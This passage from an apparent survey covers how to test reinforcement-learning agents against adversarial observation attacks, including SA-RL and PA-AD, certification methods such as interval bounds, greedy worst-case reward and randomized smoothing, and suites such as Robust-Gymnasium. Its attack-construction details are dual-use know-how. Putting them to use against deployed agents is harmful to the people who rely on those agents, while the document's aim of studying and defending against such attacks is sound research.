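- The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ with as many entries as the observation.
- The program clips s + Δ to the budget and shows the result to the victim.
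- The victim acts, earns a reward r, and the attacker receives −r.
- After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

Because its reward covers the whole episode, the attacker can learn to plan ahead. It needs to run the victim many times and see the victim's rewards, but it doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. If the victim has a memory, the attacker gets one too. The tester trains 100 to 200 attackers per victim, varying settings such as the learning rates, and keeps the victim's lowest return.

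The original paper rightly puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it names this attack. By the theorem, the attacker's best possible policy is the strongest attack, but PPO may not find it. When the victim has no memory, RS is a useful check on SA-RL. SA-RL could learn to produce the same false observations as RS, so if the victim's return is lower under RS, SA-RL has not found the best attack (leaving sampling noise aside). In the paper's full results, RS was the stronger attack on five of 28 agents. A similar failure seems to occur for some victims with memory. One of the five, the Walker2d agent that combined ATLA training with memory and the SA penalty, scored 3,663 under SA-RL but 3,239 under RS.

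### PA-AD: choosing a direction, then a perturbation

An SA-RL attacker on an Atari game with four stacked frames must output 28,224 numbers at every step. Most of the possible perturbations are redundant, because a perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action, and the game has at most 18 actions.

Sun and colleagues therefore split their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), into two components. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's behaviour, and an "actor" uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes it that way. The actor solves a new optimisation problem at each step and, despite its name, doesn't learn.

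The exact problem depends on the victim. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, as DQN does, the director names a target action â and the actor looks for

max over ŝ in B(s) of [π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ)],

where π(a|ŝ) comes from turning the action values into probabilities. If the maximum is positive, the victim takes â. For a robot with continuous actions, â is a set of motor commands, and the actor minimises ‖π(ŝ) − â‖ to bring the victim's commands as close to it as the budget allows.

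If the victim chooses at random from a list of actions, the director outputs a direction d whose entries add up to zero. With three actions, d = (−1, 1, 0) means "move probability from the first action to the second". The actor then solves

max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖, with π(ŝ) − π(s) pointing in the direction d.

The condition on direction is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the actor maximises the size of the change plus a bonus for pointing the right way. The weight of this bonus made little difference in tests on Ant, where the attacked return stayed between about −2,240 and −2,600 for weights from 0.2 to 5.

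A second theorem justifies having the actor always push as far as possible. If the victim's action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, its expected return rises or falls steadily, so the lowest return is at one end of the line. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that at least one strongest attack always pushes the policy to the limit in some direction. The director therefore only has to learn the direction, and its best policy, combined with an exact actor, gives a strongest attack.

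Both attackers receive the full state, but PA-AD's director has fewer choices to make than an SA-RL attacker. On Atari, the director picks one of at most 18 actions, while SA-RL must set every pixel. On Ant, it outputs 8 motor commands instead of 111 altered readings. PA-AD's actor also produces large changes in the victim's behaviour before the director has learned anything, while an untrained SA-RL attacker is little better than random noise. SA-RL would have the smaller search in a task with many more actions than sensor readings, and it is also the better choice when the tester can't see inside the victim.

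Sun and colleagues compared SA-RL and PA-AD on DQN agents, giving both attackers the same number of training steps and averaging scores over 1,000 episodes. In Pong, they used a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of the customary 1/255. Random noise left the score at a perfect 21, while SA-RL lowered it to 20, FGSM to −10, and PA-AD to −21, the lowest possible. In RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.0005, SA-RL lowered the score from 46,278 to 43,615, and PA-AD lowered it to 0. SA-RL's weak results must come from a failed search, because its attacker could in principle have produced the same false images as PA-AD's.

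A small state doesn't guarantee that a trained attacker will succeed either. In MountainCar, whose state has only two numbers, SA-RL reduced the return only to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute SA-RL's weaker result to the task's sparse rewards, which give an attacker little to learn from.

### How far the same agents fell

The clearest evidence for training attackers comes from agents tested against several attacks at the same budget. The table combines results from the two papers. "ATLA" is the version with memory and the SA penalty, the most robust agent in the SA-RL paper. Every return is an average over 50 episodes. For each attack, the table gives the lowest return from 30 critics for RS, 100 to 200 attackers for SA-RL, and 50 for PA-AD.

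| Robot (ε) | Agent | Nominal | Random noise | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
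| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| | ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant (0.15) | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

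The ordinary PPO agent on Hopper kept 45% of its nominal return under MAD, 25% under RS, 20% under SA-RL and 5% under PA-AD. The robustly trained agents show more clearly why the choice of attack matters. On Ant, the same ATLA agent kept 98% under MAD and 70% under SA-RL, the strongest attack at the time, but only 4% under PA-AD.

These drops are too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes. On Walker2d, the SA-PPO agent's returns under SA-RL had a standard deviation of 1,136, so the standard error over 50 episodes is about 160. PA-AD lowered the average return by 1,866.

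Each agent in the SA-RL paper is also one of 21 trained with the same settings. The researchers attacked all 21 with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, then ran SA-RL only on the agent with median robustness. The table therefore shows how agents that were typical under the older attacks fared, but not how much the other 20 from each method would have lost to SA-RL or PA-AD.

Newer attacks were not always stronger. SA-RL hurt the PPO agent on HalfCheetah more than the newer PA-AD did. Results for the same attack can also differ widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues used RS to reduce the SA-PPO agent's return on Walker2d to 2,168. A year later, the SA-RL paper reported a return of 3,808 under RS at the same budget, for what is almost certainly the same agent.

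Sun and colleagues also trained agents by the ATLA method with PA-AD as the attacker in place of SA-RL. On Ant, the agent trained with PA-AD scored 2,986 under PA-AD attack, compared with 220 for the agent trained with SA-RL. On Hopper, the agent trained with PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL. An agent can learn to resist the attacker it trained with and remain weaker against another, so a tester needs to run several kinds of attack and take the lowest score.

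Results for Atari agents are more mixed. A RADIAL-DQN agent in RoadRunner earned 39,102 without an attack. At 3/255, it earned 9,808 under 30-step PGD and 1,366 under PA-AD. SA-DQN lost less at 1/255, falling from 46,440 without an attack to 38,652 under PA-AD. SA-DQN's GWC score in the same game is zero. Its high reward under PA-AD suggests that the GWC bounds are too pessimistic, though a stronger attack may exist.

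### Attacks can show weakness but not strength

If a tester trains K attackers and measures returns J₁ to J_K, then, apart from sampling noise,

V_wc ≤ min(J₁, …, J_K).

Every score under a trained attacker is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, and training another attacker can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged. The ATLA agent's score of 3,765 on Ant and its later score of 220 are both valid bounds, but the second is far more informative. A successful attack proves that an agent is weak at that budget, but an agent may still be weak even if every attack tried so far has failed.

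A failed attack may not be good evidence that an agent is robust. When Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings of SA-RL against the ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d, only one brought the return down to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the nominal 4,472. A tester who had tried one typical setting would have concluded that the agent was almost immune. PA-AD was less sensitive to its settings, but only about a fifth of them reduced the return below 2,000. Andam and colleagues have since raised the number of learned attackers to 2,328 per agent, which makes a missed weakness less likely but can't rule one out. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that Korkmaz's 2023 work found SA and RADIAL agents still vulnerable to perturbations in directions that don't depend on the particular policy.

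Ranking two agents is even harder, because two upper bounds don't determine which worst case is lower. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD nearly eliminated the ATLA agent's lead over the SA-PPO agent. Their lowest returns before PA-AD were 4,806 and 3,028, but under PA-AD they scored 2,576 and 2,512, a gap well within the noise. To prove that one agent is more robust than another, a tester would need a guaranteed minimum return for the first that exceeds an attacked return of the second. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered such a guarantee impossible for most tasks because the tasks' dynamics and rewards are too complex. If that is right, a strong attack provides the best evidence available, even though it can establish only upper bounds.

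Choosing the attacker with the lowest measured average can also make the upper bound too low. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and each one's measured average has a standard error of 70. The lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 190 below the true value by chance. Rerunning the selected attacker on fresh episodes removes this error and takes little extra compute.

Averaging over attacks is a worse solution, though Sun and colleagues use it to pick the most robust agent for each robot. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average return than ATLA across five attacks (3,259 versus 3,178), but ATLA has the higher return under the strongest attack. Resisting random noise raises SA-PPO's average, but an attacker who wants to do damage would not use random noise.

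### Does such an attacker know too much?

The obvious objection is that few real attackers would have the trained attacker's advantages. It sees the true state at every step, may alter every observation, and trains for millions of steps against a victim that never adapts. PA-AD also needs access to the victim's network. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes its attacker as better informed than the defender, since the attacker knows the true state and, in the strongest attacks, the defender's action values. Someone who tampers with a delivery robot's sensors would probably know much less.

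Such an attacker may also control too much. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that overly aggressive attacks can make a task effectively unsolvable, while overly weak ones don't produce meaningful robustness. The warning concerns training, but a similar problem affects scoring. If no agent could do well under an attack, a low return doesn't reveal a flaw in the agent.

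Defenders of the trained attacker can reply that a worst case is meant to cover attackers nobody has met yet. An attacker who knows less but stays within the budget can't do more damage than the strongest permitted attacker. A tester who assumes the attacker has limited knowledge has to guess those limits, and a wrong guess makes the score misleading. Limits on what an attacker can physically do belong in the budget and the set B(s), where readers can see and dispute them.

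Some of the knowledge is also easier to get than it seems. SA-RL doesn't need the victim's network, and a company testing its own agent already has it. Sun and colleagues suggest that an outsider could run PA-AD on a substitute agent, as Huang and colleagues did with simpler attacks, but leave this for future work.

The reply is sound for the true worst case but weaker for the scores that papers report. Those scores come from the best attacker found so far, so they are only upper bounds on the agent's worst-case return. An agent that earns 3,000 under that attacker could earn less against an unknown one who has found something the tester missed.

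The objection is strongest where an attack is unlikely. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO scores 5,486 under random noise and SA-PPO scores 3,619. Under trained attackers, PPO scores below zero, while SA-PPO still scores about 2,500. PPO is probably the better choice for a robot with noisy sensors in a locked building, but a worst-case ranking would hide that. The score also doesn't cover opponents who act in the environment without altering the agent's observations.

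Training attackers also takes a lot of compute. Andam and colleagues needed 1,382 CPU-hours to test one method on one robot, of which PA-AD took 935, SA-RL 275 and RS 172. But they still chose these three attacks in 2026, and the falls in the table are a good reason to spend the compute. Without PA-AD, the ATLA agent on Ant would still appear to keep most of its return under attack.

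## The case for scores that hold against every attack

An agent's score under a trained attacker is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. The certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget, including any developed later, can change a given action or push the return below a given value.

One good reason to want such guarantees comes from image classification, where stronger attacks broke 13 published defences, according to work cited by Oikarinen and colleagues. Certificates can also separate agents that look the same under attack. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested nine training methods and found that some agents with the same return under PGD had enormously different guaranteed returns. For other agents, the guaranteed return equalled the return under PGD over a wide range of budgets. In those cases the two figures together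 give the exact worst-case return, which attacks alone cannot establish.

### From a range of inputs to a set of actions

The certification method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an agent receives the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. A hidden unit that computes h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is highest in the opposite case, at 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. A second unit, h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), lies between 0.5 and 0.9. These ranges are the inputs to the next layer.

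In general, if a layer computes z = Wx + b and each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, then output i lies between

bᵢ + Σⱼ min(Wᵢⱼlⱼ, Wᵢⱼuⱼ) and bᵢ + Σⱼ max(Wᵢⱼlⱼ, Wᵢⱼuⱼ).

Functions that never decrease, such as max(0, z), apply to both ends of the range.

Now let the value of steering left be h₁ + h₂ and the value of steering right be h₂ + 0.2. Without an attack these are 1.5 and 0.9, so the agent steers left. The interval bounds are 1.0 to 2.0 for left and 0.7 to 1.1 for right. Because these ranges overlap, the bounds don't rule out an attack that makes the agent steer right, even though none exists. The x₂ terms in h₁ + h₂ cancel and leave 3x₁, which is always at least 1.2, while the value of steering right is at most 1.1. The interval bound for left is too loose because it is computed as if an attacker could set h₁ and h₂ separately.

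Such errors build up from layer to layer. Other methods track how units depend on each other, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computing time.

Let Q_low and Q_up be the bounds on an action's value in state s. The set of actions that an attacker might force is then

Γ(s) = {a : Q_up(s, a) ≥ max over b of Q_low(s, b)}.

If an action is outside Γ, even its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other action, so the agent will never choose it. Γ therefore contains every action that an attack can force, but it may also contain actions that no attack can force.

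### Counting certified actions

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang and colleagues report an action certification rate, the share of steps in the test episodes at which Γ contains only the agent's own choice. Their SA-DQN agent reached 100% on Pong. No attacker could have changed any of its actions in those episodes, so its perfect score of 21 was guaranteed.

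Below 100%, the rate is much less informative about the return because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, changing one early action can send the agent down a completely different path.

A bad agent can also easily get a high certification rate, since one that ignores its observations has a rate of 100%. Robust training can make an agent less responsive to its observations. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the margin in RADIAL's penalty from half the gap between action values to three quarters, their RoadRunner agent scored 4,870 both without an attack and under PGD at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The agent trained with the standard margin of half the gap scored nearly five times as much even at 5/255. Papers that report the certification rate therefore need to report the return too.

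### The absolute and the greedy worst case

The worst-case return is hard to compute because finding exactly which actions an attacker can force in a state is NP-hard, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the episode's length. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the first problem by using Γ. Their Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC) is the lowest total reward over all sequences of actions drawn from Γ. The second problem remains. If two actions are possible at each of 80 steps, there are 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴.

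Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows only one of these sequences:

1. In the current state, compute the bounds on each action's value, and from them Γ.
2. Take the action in Γ that has the lowest value under the true observation.
3. Add the reward to the total, move to the next state, and repeat until the episode ends.

For A3C and PPO, action probabilities replace the values. The computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

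A made-up three-step game shows how the two scores can differ. The table gives the total reward that follows each action if nobody attacks afterwards.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Value | Bounds | In Γ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Start | Left | 3 | A | 9 | 7 to 11 | Yes |
| 1 | Start | Right | 2 | B | 6 | 4 to 8 | Yes |
| 2 | A | Left | 3 | C | 6 | 4.5 to 7.5 | Yes |
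| 2 | A | Right | 1 | D | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 | Yes |
| 2 | B | Left | 2 | E | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 | Yes |
| 2 | B | Right | 0 | E | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | No |
| 3 | C | Left | 3 | End | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | Yes |
| 3 | C | Right | 0 | End | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No |
| 3 | D | Left | 3 | End | 3 | 1 to 5 | Yes |
| 3 | D | Right | 0 | End | 0 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| 3 | E | Left | 2 | End | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Yes |
| 3 | E | Right | 0 | End | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No |

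Without an attack, the agent goes left three times and earns 9. GWC starts with the lower-valued action, right, which leads to B. From there Γ contains only one action per step, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The full search finds a lower total, 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, by going left and then right twice. GWC misses this path because the first action, left, has the higher value and leads to a lower total only if the attacker strikes again later. RS-style attacks have the same weakness.

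The absolute score of 4 is a true lower bound on the worst-case return. GWC can't be lower than the absolute score, because the full search includes GWC's path, but it can be above or below the true worst case. If every overlap in the table is real, the worst case is 4 and GWC is too high. If the overlaps at Start and A come only from loose bounds, no attack can move the agent off its usual path, so the worst case is 9 and GWC is too low.

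Even the absolute score is a lower bound only when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. If the environment is random, a search that tries each action once may get a lucky outcome and miss a bad one. If the policy is random, any action can occur without an attack, so an attack changes only the actions' probabilities, which a list of possible actions leaves out. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore made their A3C and PPO agents always take the most likely action during tests.

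Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a deterministic game could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. Such an agent would be perfectly robust to false observations, but its score would provide no evidence about any method. To prevent this, they used versions of the Atari games that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random. The absolute score would no longer be guaranteed in those versions.

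Oikarinen and colleagues measured how close GWC comes to the absolute score by computing both for a RADIAL-DQN agent on the start of Freeway. They tested whether the agent always earned its first point within 80 steps. At three of five budgets, the scores agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the remaining three.

This is encouraging but limited, because it covers one agent, one game and a yes-or-no outcome. Some of the agreement was also unavoidable, because 99.8% of the agent's Freeway actions are certified at its training budget. If the exceptions are spread evenly, about 85% of 80-step episodes give an attacker no chance to change an action, and in those episodes the two scores must be equal.

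The next table gives more of their Atari results at a budget of 1/255, averaged over 20 runs.

| Game | Agent | PGD | GWC | Certified actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Ordinary A3C | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 89.4% |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |
| BankHeist | Ordinary A3C | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
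| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 975 | 852 | 71.8% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 33.3 | 99.8% |

GWC is the more useful of the two attack-free scores here. A quarter of RADIAL-A3C's actions on Pong are uncertified, but its GWC is still perfect, so none of those actions lost a point along the greedy path. On Freeway, SA-DQN has the higher certification rate, but RADIAL-DQN has the higher return. However, GWC is only an estimate. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's GWC of 45,770 is above its nominal return of 44,495. The gap is within the noise, but a true lower bound on expected return could exceed the nominal figure only through sampling error.

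All three scores need a finite list of actions, so they can't be used for the simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues instead bounded how far an attack could change a robot's motor commands, but this again doesn't establish how the change affects the return. In 2026, Andam and colleagues computed bounds on their robots' policy outputs during training, but scored the trained agents only by attacking them.

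### An advantage for agents trained with bounds

Ordinary A3C scores 21 on Pong under PGD but −21 by GWC. As with SA-DQN on RoadRunner, the agent may be fragile, or the bounds may be too loose. Loose bounds could put ordinary agents at a disadvantage, because SA-DQN and RADIAL both train with output bounds.

The two versions of SA-DQN, one trained with output bounds and the other with PGD, show how much scores under attack can differ from certification rates. On Pong, both scored a perfect 21 under PGD, but Zhang and colleagues measured a certification rate of 100% for the version trained with bounds and zero for the one trained with PGD. The PGD-trained version's rate was also zero on the other three games, although under attack it kept 23.7 of its 33.9 points on Freeway and 1,006 of its 1,245 on BankHeist.

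Part of this contrast probably comes from the measurement. Training with bounds makes an agent's actions steadier, but it also favours networks whose bounds are tight. Oikarinen and colleagues note that image classifiers trained this way can get much better certificates, even from a bounding method that gives loose results on ordinary networks. RADIAL agents have a further advantage because they are trained to reduce the overlap between action bounds, and GWC scores them by that overlap.

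The choice of bounds affects the trained agent as well as its score. RADIAL-DQN agents trained with CROWN-IBP, which usually gives tighter bounds than the plain interval method, earned 35,240 on RoadRunner without an attack, compared with 44,495 for the standard version. SA-DQN trained with plain interval bounds earned nothing on BankHeist.

None of this can produce a false guarantee, because a certified action is safe however the agent was trained. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent is stable, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is fragile, especially if it trained without bounds. Testers could make the comparison fairer by scoring every agent with a bounding method that none of them used in training, and by always reporting each agent's return under attack with its score.

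### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing averages the agent's action values over many copies of the observation, each with different random noise. A small shift in the observation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it barely changes the average, however erratic the network is. The method therefore needs no bounds on the network's layers, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed agent, which may behave differently from the original.

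Wu and colleagues draw the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They rescale the smoothed values so that the network's lowest output becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the best action then has value q₁ and the second-best q₂, no attack can change the agent's choice as long as its size is at most

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042.

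That radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, not a per-pixel limit. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by the usual 1/255 gives a distance of 84/255, or 0.33, about eight times the radius in the example.

Adding noise increases σ in the formula, but it also makes observations harder to read and shrinks the gap between q₁ and q₂, so more noise doesn't always help. Agents on Freeway tolerated values of σ up to 1.0, while nearly all Pong agents did best with values between 0.01 and 0.03. On Freeway, extra noise steadily enlarged the guarantees for RADIAL and both versions of SA-DQN, but hardly at all for ordinary DQN. The version of SA-DQN trained with PGD had no certified actions under output bounds. Its good results with smoothing suggest that loose bounds were at least part of the reason, though smoothing certifies a modified agent against a different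 kind of attack.

Wu and colleagues also certify returns with two methods. One of them, CROP-LoRE, computes a radius for each lower-ranked action and searches the tree of possible sequences, much as the calculation of the absolute score does. The resulting lower bound applies only to a deterministic environment and one given starting state. It also holds only with some probability, because the smoothed values are estimated from random samples. If the chance of an error is 1 in 10,000 at each state and the search visits 1,000 states, the overall confidence is about 90%. On Pong, the method guaranteed a non-zero return only when the noise and the budget were both small.

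The other way, CROP-GRE, avoids the search. The agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, and the tester records the return over many episodes. If an attacker can shift each of H observations by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the median attacked return is at least the p′ quantile of the recorded returns, where

p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ).

With 200 steps and ε = σ/10, p′ is about 0.08, so the median return under attack is guaranteed to be at least the return that 92% of the noisy, unattacked episodes exceed. A similar bound on the mean subtracts 0.8 × ε√H/σ times the possible range of returns. In this example it subtracts more than the whole range, and Wu and colleagues call this bound too loose for practical use.

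The proof of the median bound assumes that the attacker fixes every perturbation in advance. SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation after seeing the current state, so the proof doesn't cover them.

Kumar and colleagues closed this gap with policy smoothing. The agent again adds fresh noise to each observation, but the attacker now has one budget, B, for the whole episode, and may spend it whenever it does the most damage:

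√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t. If the agent reaches some goal with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within this budget the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins 95% of the time is thus guaranteed to win at least 74% of the time when B = σ, and 36% when B = 2σ. Setting B = ε√H gives the formula for the median bound, so that bound also holds against attackers who adapt.

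Adaptive attackers make the proof difficult because they can see how earlier noise turned out and respond to it, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst combination of environment and policy is still simple, with the attacker using the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. They also construct a case that reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the task.

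To certify an expected return, they ran the smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes and applied the theorem to the whole distribution of returns. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and on a version of Pong that ends after one point, the guaranteed average return was higher than the average an undefended agent earned under attack. The method also applies to continuous actions, which they tested on a simple car-driving task.

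The guarantee was worthless on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The theorem must cover tasks in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the ones before it. The attacker also needs a total budget that grows with the number of points to remain a threat, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

The guarantees would be of little use at the usual budget of 1/255 per pixel, even for the one-point version. A round lasts about 100 steps, so changing every pixel by that much at every step requires B = 0.33 × √100 = 3.3. To guarantee that an agent with a 95% win rate still wins half its rounds, σ would have to be at least 2. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the image.

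How much smoothing lowers nominal return depends on how much noise the task tolerates. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares its method of computing the bound with Kumar and colleagues' method, also finds that adding noise makes the policy more robust until too much noise lowers the reward. A certified return is therefore meaningful only alongside σ and the smoothed agent's nominal return. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents, the agents performed far better than guaranteed, and the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too conservative or the attack too weak.

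### The total variation bound

The total variation bound needs neither a search nor added noise, and it holds in random environments too. In the corrected form from Andam and colleagues, it reads

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ 2·R_max/(1 − γ)² · D,

where both returns are discounted, R_max is again the largest reward in absolute size, and D is the largest shift in action probabilities that an attack can cause, averaged over the states that the unattacked agent visits.

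The constant is the sum of two terms. Choosing worse actions in the usual states can reduce the agent's return by up to 2·R_max·D/(1 − γ). Those actions also lead to unusual states, which can reduce it by up to a further 2γ·R_max·D/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the terms are 200 and 19,800 times R_max·D. The original version by Zhang and colleagues left out the division by 1 − γ in the first term, which made its coefficient 2 instead of 200. Andam and colleagues also replaced the largest shift in any state with the average shift, which the training code uses.

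With γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so two returns can differ by at most 200 times R_max. The bound is already that large when D is 0.01. For an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, the shift in a state is 1 if an attack can change the action and 0 otherwise, so D is at most roughly the share of uncertified actions. The bound therefore gives no information unless about 99% of actions are certified.

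RADIAL-DQN passes that test on Freeway with 99.8%. If rewards are at most 1, the bound then allows a loss of up to 40. But the agent's entire discounted return is only one or two points, because the chicken needs dozens of steps for each crossing.

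## The case for shared suites and libraries

Two papers report very different RS results for what seems to be the same Walker2d agent, which suggests that an agent's score under attack depends partly on who ran the test. If everyone used the same tasks, attacks and code, such differences would disappear, and a higher score would be due to the agent or to chance. Image classification researchers have largely achieved this, and since 2024 several groups have tried to do the same for reinforcement learning.

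### How RobustBench did it

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers. Each leaderboard fixes the images, the threat model and the budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one leaderboard lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The organisers run the test themselves instead of copying results from papers. The test is AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks:

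- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the usual classification loss
- the same attack with a loss based on the margin between the classifier's scores for different classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so an image counts in the final score only if the classifier withstood all four. It has no settings to tune, so a bad step size can't accidentally weaken it. For almost every model, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported.

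The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These features often make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack. This is good evidence that a fixed test can be nearly as strong as a custom one, at least for the models the leaderboard accepts.

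An equivalent of AutoAttack is harder to build for agents. A tester can combine attacks on a classifier image by image, because each image has one correct label and the classifier is deterministic. An agent's return varies between episodes even under the same attack, so taking the lowest return in each episode would reflect bad luck as well as attack strength. The strongest attacks on agents also have to be trained against every new victim, which takes a lot of compute, whereas AutoAttack runs on any classifier without further training.

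### Robust-Gymnasium

Robust-Gymnasium (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest collection of tasks, with more than sixty built from eleven existing sets of environments. They include walking robots, robot arms, a humanoid with two hands, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several agents. The user adds one or more "disruptors" to a task. An observation disruptor alters the state or reward the agent receives, an action disruptor alters the chosen action before the environment carries it out, and an environment disruptor alters the robot or its surroundings, such as its torso length or the wind.

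Disruptors can act at every step or only occasionally, and they can add random noise or follow an adversary. They can also act during both training and testing, or only during testing. This last choice changes what the score measures, because an agent that trains with noise has a chance to adapt to it before the test. PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell much faster when the noise was present only during testing.

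Although the library supports adversaries, Gu and colleagues mostly used random noise in their reported experiments on altered states and actions. In the HalfCheetah tests, the noise was normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Scores under random noise are a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because the ordinary PPO agent on Ant lost little to random noise but collapsed under PA-AD.

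The one adversarial test of observations used a large language model as the attacker. On Ant, the model received the robot's state and last two rewards and returned a slightly altered state, with noise limited to between 0.2 and 0.8. PPO's performance fell more under this attack than under uniform noise from the same range, and more when the attacks came every 100 steps instead of every 500. The prompt contains nothing about the victim's network, and the language model doesn't train against the victim, so the result is unlikely to be close to the worst case.

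Robust-Gymnasium doesn't prescribe a robustness score either, so two papers could both use the library and still report no metric in common. Gu and colleagues usually report the return in the environment where the agent is meant to work, with three training seeds for single agents and five for groups.

### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, took a narrower approach that produces an actual score. Their suite has six MuJoCo tasks and alters only the physics, never the observations. Each task comes with allowed ranges for up to three parameters. The hardest Hopper test varies the floor's friction from 0.1 to 3, the torso's mass from 0.1 to 3 and the thigh's mass from 0.1 to 4. (The normal torso mass is 3.53, so this test never includes the ordinary robot.)

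The suite lays an even grid over these ranges, and the tester runs the agent at every point. The worst-case score is the lowest result, and the average score is the mean. Three parameters with ten values each give only 1,000 combinations, so the tester can try them all instead of searching for the worst. A grid over false observations with 111 entries would have too many points to test. The scores don't cover parameter values between grid points or physics that changes during an episode.

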